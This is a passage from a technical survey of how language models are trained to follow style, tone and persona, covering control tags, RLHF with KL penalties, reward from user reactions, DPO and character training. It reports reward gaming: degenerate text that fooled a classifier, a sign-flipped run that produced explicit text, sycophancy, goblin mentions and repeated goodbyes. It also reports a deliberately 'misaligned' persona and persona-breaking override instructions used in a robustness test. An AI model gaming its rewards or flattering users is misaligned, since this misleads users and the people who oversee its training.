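Some other methods change less of the model than training on tags does. One finds an existing reply that fits the conversation and has a second model rewrite it in the requested style. Smith and colleagues trained such a system on the same data as their first model, which had learned directly from Image-Chat. The rewriting system produced the right style 3.3% of the time in BlendedSkillTalk conversations, compared with 5.7% for the first model. The gap was smaller in Image-Chat conversations, at 15.8% compared with 16.7%.

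The restyling model sometimes copied the retrieved sentence with little change. Its "Rustic" reply, for example, repeated the sentence word for word and added only a remark about living in the country. Retrieved replies might still have been more relevant, but the researchers did not test this.

The other alternative was Dathathri and colleagues' method, which uses a classifier to adjust the model's activations as it generates text. For a fair comparison, Smith and colleagues applied it to a dialogue model instead of the original GPT-2. They ran one test with two sentiments from film reviews and another with all 217 styles, using the 75% model for the tags.

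| Attributes | Method | Accuracy | Time per text | Training time on eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sentiments | Tags | 82.2% | 3.0 s | 10.5 h |
| 2 sentiments | Classifier steering | 76.7% | 69.4 s | 0.4 h |
| 217 styles | Tags | 7.1% | 1.7 s | 9.6 h |
| 217 styles | Classifier steering | 1.7% | 45.6 s | 13.5 h |

The sentiment result is nearly a tie. Each method produced about 90 texts, so the gap is about five texts. Classifier steering also benefited from selection, because the software generated ten texts and kept the one its classifier scored highest. Without that selection, its accuracy was 66.7%.

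With 217 styles, steering did little. The unsteered model matched the requested style 0.46% of the time, and adjusting the activations raised this to 0.69%. Picking the best of ten unsteered replies reached 1.01%, and combining the two methods reached 1.66%. The tagged model scored 7.1%, down from 11.7% in the earlier test, because every reply in this test had to begin with three words from a human reply in some arbitrary style. The tagged model also had the advantage of learning from an Image-Chat classifier's tags. Still, that alone is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference over the combined method, and the difference in speed doesn't depend on how style is judged.

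### Tags return in pretraining

Researchers returned to CTRL's idea in 2025, mainly to make pretraining (the first and longest round of training, on general text) more efficient. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way did as well on ten standard tasks as an ordinary one, using a third fewer tokens (160 billion instead of 240 billion).

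Missing tags caused the same problem as in dialogue, but worse. A model trained with an address on every document averaged 50.3 on the ten tasks when used without one, compared with 55.7 for an ordinary model. Mixing in 10% untagged text raised the score to 56.4, and keeping the untagged text for the last 10% of training raised it to 56.7. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so the difference between 56.4 and 56.7 may be noise, but the drop to 50.3 is too large to dismiss as noise.

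Replacing every address with a random string didn't reduce the benefit. The tag seems to make learning more efficient as long as it shows which documents belong together. A readable address is much more useful for control, because people can choose or invent one. The model scored 60.9% on a set of common-sense questions with a trivia site's address in front, compared with 53.6% with the address of a notoriously offensive forum. Wikipedia's address made the model's writing much less toxic.

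The tags that most speed up learning are not necessarily the best for steering. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using web addresses, quality scores, or labels for 24 topics and 24 formats as tags. Only the addresses sped up learning, but the topic and format labels were effective for steering. Fan and colleagues could not reproduce the gains that Gao and colleagues got from ending training with untagged text, possibly because the data and tests differed.

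Later in the year, *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that other kinds of metadata can speed up learning if they are fine-grained, but that coarse metadata makes no noticeable difference. However, in experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that tag-trained models were worse at inferring the hidden type of a text from a short prompt, as one might expect, since the tags had supplied that information during training.

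#### A strength setting from the missing tags

Fan and colleagues left the tag empty on 10% of their documents, much as in tag dropout. Their model can therefore predict the next word w both with the tag a and without it, given the text so far, h. This makes it possible to exaggerate the difference:

p(w) ∝ p(w | h) × [p(w | h, a) / p(w | h)]^γ

With γ = 0 the tag has no effect, with γ = 1 the model follows it normally, and higher values strengthen its effect. By Bayes' rule, the ratio in square brackets is proportional to p(a | h, w), the probability of the attribute given the text and the candidate word. The formula therefore multiplies the base model by an attribute classifier raised to the power γ, but one tagged model provides both.

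Suppose "Nice" has a probability of 0.2 as the first word of a reply about the painted kitchen, and a "cheerful" tag raises it to 0.4. The tag also lowers the probability of "How" from 0.5 to 0.25 and raises the combined probability of all other words from 0.3 to 0.35. With γ = 2, the probability of "Nice" rises further to about 0.60, and that of "How" drops to about 0.09.

Setting γ too high gives odd results. Fan and colleagues used the tags for fashion and personal blogs and asked the model why Julius Caesar was assassinated. At γ = 1, the answer began with a threat to his assassins' power and drifted to Roman dress. At γ = 2, the reason was "his taste in makeup", and at γ = 4, he "wore too much jewelry". The attribute factor is again too strong, although the sentences remain readable.

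At a moderate γ of 1.5, GPT-4o gave a model trained on tagged text 9.07 out of 10 on a health topic, compared with 7.66 for an ordinary model given the same tag and amplification. However, the prompts were already about health, and GPT-4o was rating coherence, correctness, reasonableness and relevance. The scores are therefore stronger evidence that the texts improved than that tags can change the subject.

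Developers have since used tags to train large models. StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model with 196 billion parameters, pretrained with a readable line in front of each example that gives its content type, language, domain and source. After about 3.8 trillion tokens, StepFun stopped training the model to predict this line and kept it only as input. The stated purpose was efficient learning.

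### Does a new attribute mean retraining?

The usual objection to control codes is that they are inflexible. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) argues that training-based methods need labelled data and extra computation, and that the control they teach is tied to the trained model.

For a single new attribute, the objection is mostly right. Adding a 218th style to the dialogue model would require teaching the classifier the new style, tagging the dialogues again and repeating a fine-tuning run of about ten hours on eight GPUs. The model would also learn a rare style poorly unless it was trained on examples of that style more often, which Smith and colleagues suggest but did not try. By comparison, a classifier for two sentiments took 24 minutes to train.

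The comparison changes when there are many attributes or many replies. For 217 styles, training the steering classifier took longer than fine-tuning the whole tagged model, though it needed far less memory. Even for two sentiments, where the tagged model takes longer to train, it generates replies faster than steering does, so its total GPU time is lower after about 4,400 texts. A busy service would reach that number very quickly.

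Some new attributes need no retraining. With CTRL, a user can invent a web address or combine codes to request a kind of text that nobody had tagged. Gao and colleagues used made-up addresses such as factquizmaster.com in the same way. This works only if the new code resembles codes from training. An address can suggest a trivia site or a gossip magazine, but it is hard to think of one that suggests a style such as "sympathetic but brief".

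Castillo and colleagues try to solve the problem with a vocabulary of tags broad enough to describe attributes nobody has thought of yet. They started with 65,536 features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features that each tend to respond to a recognisable kind of content. They removed unclear features and grouped similar ones, which left 844 tags. They then pretrained a model called MANCELLE-3B on text in which each stretch of roughly 256 tokens came with some tags that applied to it and some that did not. The tags enter through a separate part of the network, which the conversation cannot alter.

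To request a new attribute, a user writes a one-sentence description. The software compares it with the descriptions of the 844 tags and converts it into a combination of tags, using a correction learned from other attributes. Without the correction, the result had a similarity of only 0.03 to the combination derived from example texts, where 1 is a perfect match. The correction raised this to 0.41 for attributes outside its training data.

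In tests on 100 concepts, MANCELLE-3B expressed the requested concept more strongly than Pythia-2.8B, a model of similar size, steered with any of four methods applied after training. This supports the idea that a fixed set of tags can cover new requests. But Qwen2.5-3B, an ordinary chat model trained on far more text, did about as well when the prompt asked for the concept, and its replies were better overall. Pythia also did better than MANCELLE-3B after the researchers fine-tuned it to follow such requests. The main benefit of the separate channel is that it makes the steering harder to undo with text in the prompt.

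The broad vocabulary also shifts computation to labelling. Tagging took 5% to 10% of the computing budget, a share kept low only because the model trained on the same data nearly ten times. If all the training data had been new, tagging would have taken about half as much computation as pretraining. Gao and colleagues had a language model write a two- or three-word topic for every document, which took about as much computation as training their 1.6-billion-parameter model.

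### Switches in chat models

Chat users can now describe a tone in ordinary words, but developers still use short codes when they want a switch with one fixed meaning. The clearest example is turning reasoning on or off. Many recent models can write out their working before they answer, which helps with hard problems but wastes time on easy ones, so developers train them with one tag for reasoning and another for answering directly. *KAT-V1* (2025) includes these tags in the input but excludes them from the loss, so the model learns to follow them without learning to generate them.

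Such tags can change from one turn to the next, like the style tags in dialogue. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) puts a "think" or "no think" flag in the user's message. Repeating the flag in every turn keeps the model in one mode, and changing it switches the mode mid-conversation. In early experiments, these flags worked more reliably than cues in the hidden formatting around the messages.

Even with this two-way switch, a model can keep reasoning when reasoning is turned off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) tested Qwen3-8B on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. With reasoning on, the model solved 63% of them and wrote 11,394 tokens on average. With reasoning off, it solved 24% and still wrote 4,062 tokens, more than twice as many as an older model with no reasoning mode. These answers contained the word "wait" 646 times, a sign that the model was still working through the problems.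 Training on more data made these answers much shorter but didn't fully separate the modes.

Stronger wording may not be enough either. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) compares six settings, ranging from encouraging reasoning to forbidding it and even writing the first words of the final answer for the model. Its main finding is that models keep thinking when told not to.

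## Reinforcement learning from human comparisons of style

A model trained on tags imitates labelled examples, whereas a model trained with reinforcement learning learns from replies it writes itself. A person or a program gives each reply a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Nobody has to write a cheerful reply or find one in a dataset, as long as a person or a program can recognise one.

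In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI based the reward on people's choices between texts, a method now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Their style experiments used stories rather than dialogues, and the model continued excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens from books with 24 tokens of its own. In the formulas below, x is the excerpt and y is the continuation, but the same mathematics applies to a dialogue history and a reply.

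### From choices to a score

The method has four steps:

1. The base model writes four continuations of the same excerpt.
2. A person picks the best one, meaning the most "positive and happy" in one task and the most "vividly descriptive" in the other.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give any continuation a score, r(x, y).
4. The language model writes about two million new continuations. The reward model scores them, and a training algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the language model's weights to raise the scores.

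Ziegler and colleagues first asked people for scores from 1 to 10. Two careful people often used the scale differently, many scores bunched around 7 and 8, and people's standards drifted as the model changed. Choosing the best of four avoids these problems and makes good use of the time a person spends reading the excerpt.

Let y_b be the continuation that the person chose. The reward model's training minimises the loss

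L(r) = −E[ log( e^r(x, y_b) / Σᵢ e^r(x, yᵢ) ) ]

where the sum covers all four continuations and E is the average over all comparisons. The fraction is the probability that the reward model gives to the person's choice. Suppose the four scores are 0, 0, 1 and 2. The last continuation then has a probability of 0.61, so the loss is 0.49 if the person chose it. If the person chose one of the continuations with a score of 0, the loss is 2.49, and training moves the scores much further.

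Adding the same number to all four scores doesn't change the fraction, so comparisons determine only the differences between scores. The researchers therefore rescaled the scores to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 on the base model's continuations. The reward model began as a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, so it didn't have to learn English from a few thousand choices.

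The reward model makes the method practical by reducing the amount of human labelling it needs. Training uses 5,000 human comparisons and two million continuations, so the reward model scores 400 continuations for each comparison a person makes.

### The KL penalty

The language model doesn't train on r alone. Write ρ for the base model and π for the model in training, which starts as a copy of it. The full reward is

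R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ]

The second term is the KL penalty. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of this logarithm over the texts that π writes. If π makes a continuation ten times as likely as the base model does, the penalty for that continuation is 2.3β. β sets how much reward it takes to offset a given departure from the base model.

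Ziegler and colleagues tested what happens without the penalty, using a classifier trained on Amazon reviews as the reward. They printed two samples for each of three openings, and all six continuations were "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier rated such text 99.97% likely to be positive. It had learned to separate good reviews from bad ones, but not to give nonsense a low score. When they added a bonus for varied output, the model produced different text that was still nonsense.

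The penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward is reliable. It also defines part of the task, because the human labellers judged only style, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the continuation coherent and on topic.

They adjusted β during training, raising it when the model strayed too far from the base model and lowering it when the model stayed too close. The target divergence was 6 nats for descriptiveness and 10 nats for sentiment, where a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. With a divergence of 10 nats, a model could write only the most cheerful 1 in 22,000 or so of the base model's continuations, if it kept their relative probabilities the same. With 6 nats, the figure is about 1 in 400.

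### What the training aims for

The best possible model under this reward has a simple formula. For a fixed x, training looks for the probabilities π(y | x) that maximise

Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y | x) log[ π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ]

with both sums over all possible texts y. The probabilities must add up to one, which a Lagrange multiplier λ enforces. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the short derivation. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y | x) to zero gives

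r(x, y) − β( log[ π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ] + 1 ) + λ = 0

and therefore

log π(y | x) = log ρ(y | x) + r(x, y)/β + a constant

The constant is the same for every y, so taking exponentials and rescaling gives the optimum:

π*(y | x) ∝ ρ(y | x) × exp( r(x, y)/β )

Each text keeps its base probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Now let the reward be the logarithm of an attribute classifier's probability, r = log p(a | x, y), and set β = 1. The exponential cancels the logarithm, leaving

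π*(y | x) ∝ ρ(y | x) × p(a | x, y)

By Bayes' rule, this is p(y | x, a), the distribution needed for control. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue for this view of the method in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The base model is the prior, the reward provides the evidence, and training moves the model towards the posterior. Drawing replies from the base model and rejecting the unsuitable ones targets the same distribution, but that work must be repeated for each reply, while reinforcement learning stores the result in the weights.

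For other values of β, the second factor becomes p(a | x, y) to the power 1/β. A small β therefore works like a high strength setting. With the three replies about the painted kitchen and "cheerful" as the attribute, the optimum changes as follows:

| β | "How long did it take?" | "Nice, I bet it looks good." | "Hooray! Best kitchen ever!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
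| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Without a penalty, the model's best strategy is to say "Hooray!" every time. Korbak and colleagues point out that this collapse would happen even if the reward measured cheerfulness perfectly, because repeating the single highest-scoring reply would still earn the most reward.

The penalty changes which strategy has the highest total. At β = 1, always saying "Hooray!" gets an average reward of −0.11 (rewards are negative here because they are logarithms of probabilities) and a penalty of 2.30, for a total of −2.41. The unchanged base model has no penalty, and its total is −1.60. The mixture in the β = 1 row has a total of −1.20, the highest possible.

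The result also depends on how one turns a judgement into a number. Ziegler and colleagues' review classifier gave log odds, log[p/(1 − p)], instead of log p. Log odds rise steeply as p approaches one, so using them favours extreme replies. With log odds as the reward and β = 1, "Hooray!" would get a probability of 0.71 instead of 0.30. A reward model trained on comparisons gives neither quantity, but e^r plays a similar role to p(a | x, y), because the training loss models the chance that a person picks the text as proportional to e^r.

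#### Where practice falls short of the formula

PPO approaches the optimum but does not reach it. In the review-classifier experiment, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best achievable reward and found that their model was still well below it after two million continuations, although longer training closed most of the gap.

The penalty is also lopsided. *ARMOR* (2026) explains, for models trained on reasoning problems, that the penalty discourages text that is unlikely under the base model but doesn't discourage the loss of valid alternatives. In the kitchen example, a model that never asked "How long did it take?" would lose 60% of the base model's replies but incur a penalty of only 0.92β. A model that always gave a reply the base model writes once in a million attempts would incur a penalty of 13.8β. A trained model can therefore become monotonous while staying fluent.

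*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this with very simple models that choose each token based on the one before it. At β = 0.02, the outputs met the requirement 99.6% of the time on average but lost almost all their variety. All eight base models showed the same pattern.

### Results on stories

For the main comparisons, Ziegler and colleagues had each model continue 1,024 excerpts and asked three people to judge each case. The percentages show how often the majority preferred the model trained on 5,000 comparisons.

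| Compared with | Sentiment | Descriptiveness |
|---|---|---|
| The base model | 88% | 86% |
| A model rewarded by the review classifier | 77% | Not tested |
| A model trained on 20,000 comparisons | 48% | 47% |
| A model trained on 5,000 comparisons collected throughout its training | 50% | 48% |

The second row matters most for anyone without labelled data. Amazon reviews provide huge numbers of free sentiment labels, but a few thousand judgements of the right kind of text worked better, because a happy scene in a novel doesn't read like a five-star review. One model trained with the review classifier as its reward continued a scene about two hearths and a man named Gunnar with "I love this. I love this whole room."

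Using four times as many comparisons brought no improvement, and neither did collecting them during training so that people could judge the model's newer output. But 5,000 comparisons may not always be enough. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the review classifier made the choices instead of a person, and the researchers needed 20,000 to 60,000 choices to do nearly as well as when they used the classifier's score directly. However, that experiment measured the exact score, which can show small improvements that a majority vote can miss.

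The human choices were noisy. In the sentiment task, two labellers picked the same continuation 38% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Even two of the researchers agreed only 62% of the time, partly because all four continuations came from the same model and often none was clearly the happiest. Scattered errors like these have a limited effect, as with the classifier's style tags.

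#### What the model learned as "positive"

Ziegler and colleagues printed nine sentiment samples for three randomly chosen openings. The trained model mentions a smile in seven of the nine, and the base model in none. In one, set at a police station, the constable "stood up and smiled as he saw them". Training changed what happens in the story as much as how the model tells it. The labellers had instructions to consider the characters' moods and the events as well as the narrator's mood, so the reward did not distinguish style from content.

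Labellers from the same pool, at the data company Scale AI, provided the training comparisons and judged the result. A high score therefore shows that the model learned what these people choose, which may differ from what the researchers wanted. The two clearly differed in the same study's summarisation tasks, where models trained on 60,000 comparisons learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. The researchers suspect that some labellers checked for copied text as a quick test of accuracy.

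#### The reversed reward

One faulty training run shows what each term contributes. While reorganising their code, the researchers accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever labellers liked least. They would normally have expected incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model learned to produce text with negative sentiment that stayed close to natural language.

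Labellers were instructed to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, but the model soon wrote only such text, no matter how innocent the opening was. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggested giving every labeller a way to stop the process, like the cord that halts a Toyota assembly line.

### Learning from how people react in a chat

In conversation, the other person's response can supply the reward. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, put more than 40 dialogue models on a website and recorded 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a model's reply. They then computed rewards from the recordings:

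- positive sentiment in the user's messages, including a shift from negative to positive
- longer conversations and more words typed by the user
- laughter, counted as the number of times the user typed "ha"
- similarity in meaning between the user's message and the reply
- questions asked by the model

The researchers trained only on recorded chats because they wanted to test a model before letting it talk to people. Learning from recordings alone is harder. Their method, Q-learning, estimates the total future reward of each of the 20,000 tokens that could come next. For tokens that rarely occur in the recordings, the estimate is little more than a guess. The model tends to choose tokens whose value it has overestimated, and without new conversations it cannot correct the error.

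Without a KL penalty, the model earned the reward for questions by asking one in every turn and making each reply as long as the software allowed. It produced phrases such as "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, it wrote more naturally and became polite and cheerful. One reply to "hey, what's up?" included "i'm so happy that you're not alone". Ninety people rated the models on a seven-point scale. In one version of the method, fluency was 2.36 without the penalty and 3.73 with it.

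The model became more cheerful because cheerful replies had drawn friendly responses in the recordings, although nobody had labelled replies as cheerful for this training. But the penalised models were rated no higher in quality than the model they started from.

The same group ran a larger study, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, with 45,179 recorded pairs and 80 new raters. As in the first study, they also trained separate models on single rewards. The average ratings out of seven have a margin of error of about half a point:

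| Reward | Quality | Diversity | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.65 | 4.05 | 3.08 |
| Positive sentiment in the user's messages | 2.60 | 2.90 | 3.23 |
| Positive sentiment in the model's own replies | 1.90 | 1.88 | 3.20 |
| Questions asked by the model | 2.43 | 2.63 | 2.70 |
| Less repetition | 2.48 | 2.95 | 3.65 |

Rewarding the model's own positive tone, the most direct form of style control, made its replies more positive than those of the base model and those of a model that had learned about sentiment during ordinary training. But of the eight rewards that Jaques and colleagues tried, this one gave the lowest quality rating, and the replies lost more than half their diversity score. The researchers suspect that there were too few recordings, which left the model with a narrow set of phrases that had worked before. The older networks they used may also have contributed,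 so the figures are weak evidence of how much variety a modern model would lose.

#### Reactions from a large service

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, drew on far more reactions by using the hearts that users of Meta's assistant can attach to replies. About one reply in a thousand gets a heart. They trained a reward model on a million replies, including 100,000 with hearts, to predict whether a reply would receive one. They used this score, together with scores for helpfulness and safety, to train a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. A KL penalty again limited how far training changed the model.

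They tested three versions on live traffic, with at least a million prompts each:

| Weight of the heart score | Change in hearts | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone with more exclamation marks. Average length hardly changed, so longer replies do not explain the extra hearts. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

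Goodbyes increased because people often leave a heart at the end of a chat, and messages containing "bye" in the data were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye several times in a row to a user who was still typing. Both trained versions also ended their replies with a question about half as often.

Reactions therefore reduce the need for labelling, but they don't let a developer choose which attribute the model learns. Meta's model learned to be cheerful because its users reward cheerfulness, but no obvious user reaction would teach a model to be formal or dry. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward. The update made the model overly supportive, and the company's early assessment was that this reward may have been one of several causes.

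### Classifiers and rules as the reward

If a program can already recognise the attribute, its output can serve as the reward, with no new human judgements. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Dialogue Generation with Disentangled Multi-grained Style Specification and Attribute Consistency Reward*, did this for five attributes of dialogue replies: sentiment, length, question-asking, specificity and relatedness to the previous message. They labelled the replies in two public dialogue datasets using an existing sentiment tool and a few simple rules.

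They first trained a small model with the attribute values as inputs, as with control codes. They then had it write replies and rewarded it for matching those values. For a yes-or-no attribute such as question-asking, the reward was 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Attributes with ordered levels allowed partial credit, so a medium reply got 0.5 when a long one was requested.

For each message, the model wrote two replies. One reply, ŷ, took the likeliest word at every step, and the other, yˢ, came from random sampling. With z for the requested values, the loss was

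L = −[ R(yˢ) − R(ŷ) ] × log p(yˢ | x, z)

Training makes the sampled reply more likely if it matches the request better than the model's own default reply, and less likely if it matches worse. This comparison avoids rewarding the model for matches it would have produced anyway. Using this loss alone damaged fluency, so Hu and colleagues kept training on real replies at the same time, which did a similar job to the KL penalty.

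On Persona-Chat, a set of conversations between people playing characters, the second stage had these effects:

| Attribute | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Question-asking | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Length | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| Sentiment | 75.1% | 84.3% |
| Relatedness | 70.0% | 73.9% |
| Specificity | 64.5% | 75.1% |

Sentiment and specificity improved most, while question-asking had almost no room to improve. The second stage also helped when the requested sentiment didn't match the reply a person gave, raising accuracy from 65.4% to 78.2%. This test is closer to real control because a user may want a cheerful reply where most people would give a neutral one.

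However, the same tools supplied the reward and measured the accuracy, so part of the gain may come from the model learning the sentiment tool's mistakes. Three people also rated 100 replies from each version. Average readability fell from 3.29 to 3.17 out of 5 and coherence from 3.30 to 3.15, while content richness rose from 3.20 to 3.36. These changes are small, but the researchers noticed occasional grammatical errors after the second stage. The raters didn't judge whether the replies had the requested sentiment, so the study has no independent check of the improvement in style.

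#### A reward for being nerdy

Large commercial models can also learn a scorer's quirks. ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the model's habit of mentioning goblins to the reward meant to encourage that personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to favour answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same problem. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

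Training applied the reward only when the instructions asked for the Nerdy style, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI thinks this happened partly because some of the model's goblin-filled answers became examples for later training. A reward for one style can therefore change the model's default style too, whereas a control code has no effect when the user leaves it out.

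### Comparisons are labels too

Reinforcement learning does not need dialogues labelled for an attribute, but it still needs some way to identify the attribute. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, people made 5,000 choices for sentiment and another 5,000 for descriptiveness. Each attribute also needed its own reward model and training run. The total human work was somewhat larger, because the labelling company tested its workers with extra questions and discarded the answers of those who did badly.

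Picking the happiest of four short texts takes less skill than writing a happy one, and it needs only unlabelled openings, which are plentiful. The labels also describe the model's own text in context, unlike labels on reviews or news stories.

Comparisons work much less well for rare styles. If the base model writes in a style once in a thousand replies, a set of four will contain an example about 0.4% of the time, so only about 20 of 5,000 comparisons would help train the reward model on that style. Cheerful and descriptive sentences are common in novels, which probably helps explain why so few comparisons were enough. For a rare style, one would first have to make it more common, for example by fine-tuning on a few written examples or by asking for it in a prompt.

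A language model can also make the choices instead of people, as in Cho, Kim and Cheong's personality training. People then only have to describe each new attribute, but the reward is only as good as the model's judgements of the style.

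## Training a lasting persona into a chat assistant

Most people who open a chat assistant never ask for a particular tone, so the developer has to choose one. Character training gives an assistant a default manner that appears without a tag or an instruction. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes in detail the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude, and plays a large part in training. The approach changes slightly from one Claude model to the next, according to Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026).

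*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) presented the first open method for training a persona into a chat assistant, when the large companies had not disclosed their full methods. It needs no human comparisons of responses. People write roughly ten sentences describing the persona, along with some sample questions, and language models write nearly everything else.

### From ten sentences to a persona

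Maiya and colleagues started with three small chat models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. They trained each one to take on 11 personas, including sarcastic, remorseful, poetic, loving and "misaligned", which hides harmful advice behind a helpful manner. Each persona went through five steps:

1. The researchers write a constitution, a list of about ten statements in the first person. One statement for the humorous persona begins "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".
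2. They take user messages from an existing dataset and write several new ones for each statement. A larger model expands the new ones into a longer list.
3. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers every message with the constitution in its system prompt, the standing instructions it reads before the conversation. These are the chosen replies. The student, meaning the model in training, answers the same messages without the constitution, and these are the rejected replies.
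4. Direct preference optimisation trains the student to favour the chosen replies.
5. The student writes texts about itself and conversations with itself, and the researchers train it further on those.

When asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama model wrote only that it couldn't help. The sarcastic version guessed that the user wanted to be the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, and the poetic version mentioned rivers carving stone. Both still declined to name a seller, so the persona changed only the style of the refusal.

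The third step needs no one to label the replies. It always treats the reply from the model that had the constitution as the better one, without checking whether it is. Because the two replies also come from different models, the student can learn habits unrelated to the persona. If GLM 4.5 Air tends to write longer answers than the student, for example, the student can learn to do the same along with the sarcasm.

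### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023. It learns from pairs of replies without a separate reward model and without the trial and error of reinforcement learning. The derivation starts from the optimum under a KL penalty, π*(y | x) ∝ ρ(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β), with ρ for the base model. Solving this for the reward gives

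r(x, y) = β log[ π*(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible reply, but it is the same for all replies to one message.

Now write y⁺ for the chosen reply and y⁻ for the rejected one. With two options, the model of human choice that Ziegler and colleagues used for four becomes σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The subtraction cancels Z(x), which leaves a loss that depends only on the model in training, π, and the base model:

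L = −log σ( β log[ π(y⁺ | x) / ρ(y⁺ | x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻ | x) / ρ(y⁻ | x) ] )

Training raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the base model and lowers the probability of the rejected one. It needs only a fixed set of such pairs.

In the painted kitchen example, suppose "Nice, I bet it looks good." is the chosen reply and "How long did it take?" is the rejected one. Their base probabilities are 0.3 and 0.6. Before training, π equals ρ, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training swaps the two probabilities, then with β = 1 the formula gives the chosen reply an 80% chance of being preferred, and the loss drops to 0.22. With β = 0.1, the value Maiya and colleagues used, the chance is only 53% and the loss is 0.63, so training keeps raising the chosen reply's probability relative to the rejected one's.

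To reach 90% at β = 0.1, the odds of the chosen reply against the rejected one must grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion. A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if each reply has 100 tokens, changing every token's probability by about a tenth is enough.

The loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between the two replies, so it can fall even when both become less likely, provided the rejected reply's probability drops further. Maiya and colleagues added a small term that directly raises the probability of the chosen reply, and a per-token KL penalty for stability.

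### Data the model writes about itself

In the last step, the student learns from its own replies instead of another model's. The researchers gave it ten prompts about its character, such as a request for a long Wikipedia-style biography of itself, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. A Llama model with the nonchalant persona wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and listed eight guiding principles that essentially restated its constitution.

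The student also held 2,000 conversations with itself, each ten turns long, playing the same persona on both sides. In one, two sarcastic speakers described in extreme detail the process of watching paint dry. The prose varied much more in the conversations than in the biographies, and including the conversations made the final model's writing better. The last training step was ordinary fine-tuning on all 12,000 texts.

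Maiya and colleagues suspect that these texts help because they fill in details of the persona that a ten-sentence constitution leaves open. They did not vary the amount or the source of the texts, which would have tested that explanation.

### Does the persona stick?

Asking a model to describe its own personality is a poor test because its answers only weakly match people's impressions of it. Maiya and colleagues measured what they call revealed preferences. They gave a model two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", told it to choose one to adopt without naming its choice, and had it answer a real user's message. GLM 4.5 Air then judged which trait the reply showed. They used 25,000 such choices to give each trait an Elo score, as in chess, so a trait gained more from being chosen over a high-scoring trait than over a low-scoring one.

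The loving persona raised the scores of gentle traits and lowered those of traits like arrogance, even though the constitutions focus on wanted behaviour. It also made the three models' trait rankings more alike, raising their average agreement from 0.44 to 0.87, where 1 means identical rankings. Some of this increase may come from their shared teacher.

The researchers then tried to make the models drop their personas. They added eight instructions to 500 prompts, such as one to ignore any role-play and answer in line with "your real identity", and used a classifier to identify the persona in each reply. Models with only a system prompt often returned to the standard assistant voice. Steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's internal activations, preserved the persona much better in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. On average, the trained models kept their personas best.

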